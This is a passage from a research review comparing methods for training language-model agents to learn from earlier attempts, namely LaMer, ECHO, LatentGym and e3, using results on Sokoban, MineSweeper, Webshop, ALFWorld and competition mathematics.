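Within three attempts, LaMer gained 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop over ordinary training without memory. (The paper's abstract has the last two the wrong way round.)

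On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary model at the first attempt, but this can be worthwhile because its objective also rewards wins at later attempts. On MineSweeper, LaMer won 44.1% of games at the first attempt, another 22.3% at the second and another 8.0% at the third. Its expected return was therefore $10(0.441+0.6\times0.223+0.36\times0.080)$, or 6.0. The ordinary model won 52.0%, 2.9% and 0.2%, for an expected return of 5.4. When the first attempt failed, LaMer won the second 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary model.

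That comparison is unfair because the ordinary model had no access to its earlier attempts, so the researchers also gave it LaMer's memory at test time. Its score rose by 3.8 points on Sokoban and 5.3 on MineSweeper but fell by 1.2 on Webshop. LaMer still led by 8 to 15 points, so most of its advantage came from training the model to use the memory.

LaMer took about twice as long to train, because the attempts in a series have to run one after another. The experiments didn't test whether ordinary reinforcement learning would catch up if it were given the same training time. LaMer doesn't always do worse at the first attempt, though. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it won 47.7% of MineSweeper games at the first attempt, compared with 39.1% for ordinary training. Within three attempts, the figures were 65.6% and 42.2%.

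The written reflections mattered most on Sokoban. When LaMer carried forward only the old moves, it solved 34.8% of those puzzles within three attempts, fewer than an agent with ordinary training. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4%. Reflections alone also worked better than moves and reflections together on the other two tasks, perhaps because they are shorter. *MAGE* (2026), a later method of the same kind, carries forward only reflections.

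The reflections are not always sound. In one MineSweeper example from Jiang and colleagues, the model recommends a cell for two contradictory reasons, first that it is far from every opened cell and then that it is next to one showing a 2.

LaMer also reduced the variety of the model's play less than ordinary training did. The researchers sampled many games per task and measured the entropy of the sequences of moves. The untrained model had the highest entropy and the model given ordinary training had the lowest. Some variety is useful when an agent gets several attempts, because a sequence of moves that failed on a MineSweeper board will fail again on the same board.

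### Harder puzzles and unfamiliar chores

The researchers then tested the trained models on Sokoban puzzles with more boxes and MineSweeper boards with more mines. Both methods did worse as the difficulty rose, but LaMer stayed ahead at every level. On the hardest puzzles, it led by 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. If these are also results within three attempts, LaMer kept most of its lead on Sokoban but lost about three quarters of its lead on MineSweeper.

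The test on unseen tasks used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agents trained on four kinds of chore and not on two others. These are the success rates in per cent.

| Chore | In training | Prompting only | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine an object under a light | Yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean an object and put it away | Yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
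| Heat an object and put it away | Yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool an object and put it away | No | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Put two objects somewhere | No | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 23 and 14 points on the two unseen chores. Ordinary reinforcement learning generalised too, scoring about 15 points higher than prompting on each. Both chores are close to ones in training. Cooling an object differs from heating it mainly in the appliance, and putting away two objects means doing a familiar chore twice. The results are good evidence of transfer to related tasks, but they don't show what happens when a task needs a different method. The researchers didn't report how the ordinary model performed on these chores with LaMer's memory, so some of the lead may come from the memory.

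*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) uses linked attempts to train agents that search for information, and also reports better results than training on outcomes alone.

### Carrying a lesson to the next task

In LaMer, later attempts repeat the same task, so the agent can reuse specific facts such as the position of a mine. Deployed agents more often move on to a different but related task. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces seven kinds of game to study this case.

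In one task, the agent guesses a series of numbers between 1 and 1,000. The agent isn't told that every number is either 137 or 793. In the researchers' illustration, it finds the first number in nine turns by repeatedly halving the range. An agent that has noticed the pattern needs only one or two guesses for each number.

In the experiments, strong commercial models could miss even simple patterns, or notice them but fail to use them reliably. Training models with GRPO over whole series of games made them better at finding and using patterns, and the improvement carried over to new patterns and to games left out of training. Training that reported only success or failure after each game transferred more robustly than training that also revealed the right answer. A model that always sees the answer may have less need to learn how to gather evidence.

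In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a second model, which reads an agent's past attempts and writes instructions for future tasks. The trained model's instructions helped more than an untrained version's on most of the held-out task families.

Another approach is to train agents to explore at test time before they attempt the task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that agents trained with ordinary task rewards explored narrowly and repetitively. Its method adds separate training runs that reward the agent for discovering important places, objects and possible actions. ExpGen, the method that did well in the Procgen mazes, also trained exploration separately.

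### Credit for what a question rules out

LaMer's return gives a failed attempt credit for a later success even if the failure taught the model nothing. ECHO, the method that Nath and colleagues tested on the secret-number game, avoids this by scoring each question separately. The main part of the reward is the share of remaining candidates that the answer removes:

$$r_t=\frac{|C_t|-|C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}$$

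Here $C_t$ is the set of numbers still possible before question $t$. Smaller terms reward new questions and penalise repeated ones. The agent also gets a bonus for finding the number, and a larger one if it does so sooner.

Suppose the secret is 8, the candidates are the numbers from 1 to 10, and the model plays four games with this secret. ECHO compares each question with the questions asked on the same turn in the other games. With only the main reward, the opening questions might score as follows.

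| Opening question | Answer | Numbers removed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it even? | Yes | 5 | 0.5 | +0.90 |
| Is it greater than 5? | Yes | 5 | 0.5 | +0.90 |
| Is it a perfect square? | No | 3 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| Is it divisible by 7? | No | 1 | 0.1 | −1.51 |

The question about 7 gets a negative advantage even if the model later wins that game. A question's value also changes during the game. Once earlier answers show that the number is even, asking whether it is divisible by 2 rules out no numbers and scores 0.

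A poor question can still remove many candidates by luck. If the secret had been 7, asking about divisibility by 7 would have removed nine of the ten numbers. But if a share $p$ of the candidates would give the answer yes, the expected reward over all possible secrets is $2p(1-p)$. That is 0.18 for the question about 7 and 0.5, the maximum, for a question that splits the list in half. Training therefore favours halving the list, and 61% of the clues that the ECHO model received were about ranges, compared with 23% for the GRPO model.

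The GRPO model received the same rewards, so the two versions differed only in how training assigned credit. In the final evaluation, the untrained model found the number in 8.0% of games, the GRPO model in 14.7% and the ECHO model in 45.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, reached 43.1% without special training. The ECHO model also recovered better from wasted questions, finding the number in 32% of games where at least one new question had ruled nothing out, compared with 9% for the GRPO model.

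Training used secrets up to 100, while the evaluation allowed secrets up to 200. Nath and colleagues don't report a separate score for the larger numbers, so we can't tell from the 45.3% how well the method generalised to them. The ECHO model solved about 70% of games at the end of training, and the larger numbers may explain part of the drop.

The agent had ten questions, and eight are enough to identify any number up to 200 if each one halves the remaining possibilities. The agent therefore played far from optimally, although unhelpful answers may have hurt its performance. Even a reference player that could see the secret number when choosing its questions solved only 86% of games.

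### What the theorem adds

Nath and colleagues' hidden-string theorem shows that a policy that ignores its belief will almost always fail at some long tasks, but not that this is true of every task with feedback.

The secret-number game doesn't strictly require a policy to adapt to earlier answers, though adapting makes good questions easier to find. Seven fixed questions, one for each binary digit of the number, would identify any secret up to 100. A policy could ask them in order without using any of the answers, and the program that keeps the list of candidates would be left with only one.

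The prompts also list the numbers that are still possible. A program updates this list after each answer, so the model doesn't have to work out which numbers remain. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that scoring each question helps a model learn to ask useful ones, but it is a weaker test of whether a model can learn to keep track of evidence.

In a second experiment, a model had to rebuild a block structure from the descriptions of three other models, each of which saw only one side. The reward for each move was mainly the change in how closely the structure matched the target. The test used 20 structures that had not appeared in training. After one training run with ECHO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed a larger share of them than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 5. Training required the target structure, but not a list of every possible structure.

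### Searching within one answer

LaMer and ECHO both rely on responses from outside the model. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to try, check and revise within one long answer. They wanted it to keep improving when allowed to write longer answers than in training.

Suppose a model guesses repeatedly and always recognises a correct guess. If each guess fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of success within $k$ guesses is $1-p^k$. With $p=0.9$, that chance is 10% for one guess, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Training can lower $p$ by improving the first guess, or raise $k$ by teaching the model to continue after a failure.

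More guesses help only if the model can check them. In the arithmetic task Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, it might have to try several combinations before it finds 3 × 5 + 7, but checking that one is easy. When multiplying long numbers, however, the 3-billion-parameter model tested was poor at checking its answers.

On Countdown, models trained with 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving when the researchers let them write 8 to 16 times as much. On multiplication, writing 16 times as much added at most two percentage points. The researchers then fine-tuned the same starting model on multiplication solutions that included checks of intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning then produced a model that benefited from longer answers. This is good evidence that the earlier multiplication model gained little from writing more because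 it lacked the ability to check its work.

GRPO encourages longer searches because its penalty for a wrong answer also lowers the probability of the token that ends the answer. Some of that probability moves to tokens that continue the search, such as "Wait" followed by another check. When researchers removed the penalty and trained only on correct answers, the number of attempts within an answer stopped growing on Countdown, and the entropy of the next token collapsed.

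The token limit during training must be high enough to allow this search. On the easiest third of the mathematics problems, a model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens learned to stop early, and it did no better writing 32,000 tokens than 8,000. Starting with a limit of 16,000 made training less effective. With a limit of 8,000, adding hard problems shortened the model's answers, because long attempts at those problems hit the limit and received no reward. Zhang and colleagues' 32-token limit penalised written working in the same way.

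The full method therefore trains on easy problems with 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with 16,000. Setlur and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, which could already write long solutions. They tested the trained model on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another student competition.

| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts | HMMT, one attempt | HMMT, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.5% | 65.2% | 22.2% | 54.9% |
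| After e3 | 43.8% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 56.1% |

Accuracy kept rising up to 32,000 tokens, twice the longest training limit, whereas other open models gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000 on AIME. This result does extend beyond the training conditions, but only in length. The problems were still competition mathematics, and a longer answer gives the model more chances to use methods it already has.

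The results also show no loss of pass@k up to 32 attempts, unlike many of the results that Yue and colleagues collected. But the gain of two percentage points at 32 attempts is weak evidence that the model can solve new problems, because AIME has 30 problems and two percentage points is less than one problem. Yang found that some small models fell behind their base model only after more than 32 attempts, and Setlur and colleagues did not test that many.

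### What each method needs

All of these methods need a way to grade results during training, but they differ in what signals failure to the model at test time. The table includes BARL, which also trains a model to change its approach within one answer.

| Method | Source of feedback at test time | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| LaMer | The task reports whether each attempt succeeded | The model can restart from the same position |
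| ECHO | Another agent answers questions or responds to moves | Training can measure progress exactly, for example with a list of candidates |
| BARL | The model's own judgement | The model's samples contain several plausible answers during training |
| e3 | The model's own checks | The model is better at checking answers than at finding them |

LaMer's requirements are easiest to meet in a game, because restarting elsewhere may be impossible or expensive. An agent that buys the wrong shoes in Webshop can simply start over, while a real customer would have to return them.

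ECHO requires less of the task at test time, because a question can be useful without ending in failure, but its training signal is harder to obtain. Nath and colleagues note that medical diagnosis and web search have no short, exact list of hypotheses, so a trainer would have to estimate how much each question helped.

### From games to a single mathematics answer

LaMer's first-attempt success rate is its most comparable result to solving a mathematics problem with one final answer and no feedback. On MineSweeper and Webshop, Qwen succeeded at the first attempt less often with LaMer than with ordinary training. On Sokoban, the two rates were about the same.

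A failed attempt also gives less information in mathematics. In MineSweeper, hitting a mine shows where it is, which is still useful on the next attempt. In Sokoban, as in a mathematics problem, the model can see everything from the start, so a failed attempt mainly shows that one plan did not work. LaMer's second attempts succeeded after 17% of first failures on Sokoban, compared with 40% on MineSweeper and 52% on Webshop. Sokoban may also be harder for the model, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to mathematics.

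For a model working alone, errors in its own checks limit what a longer search can achieve. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $q$. The model accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, and it keeps trying until it accepts something. If the attempts and checks are independent, the accepted answer is right with probability

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

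With $q=0.1$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, this limit is 50%, however long the model continues. Reducing $b$ to 0.01 raises the limit to 91%. If the model accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, the limit is 10%, the same as for a single guess. In a game that reports failure correctly, $b$ is zero, so the limit disappears.

In practice, a model's checks are also not independent of its attempts. A model that fails to account for the repeated E in LEVEL and counts 60 arrangements may make the same mistake when it checks, and so accept the wrong answer with confidence. Running a program that lists the arrangements would give it outside feedback, much as a game does.
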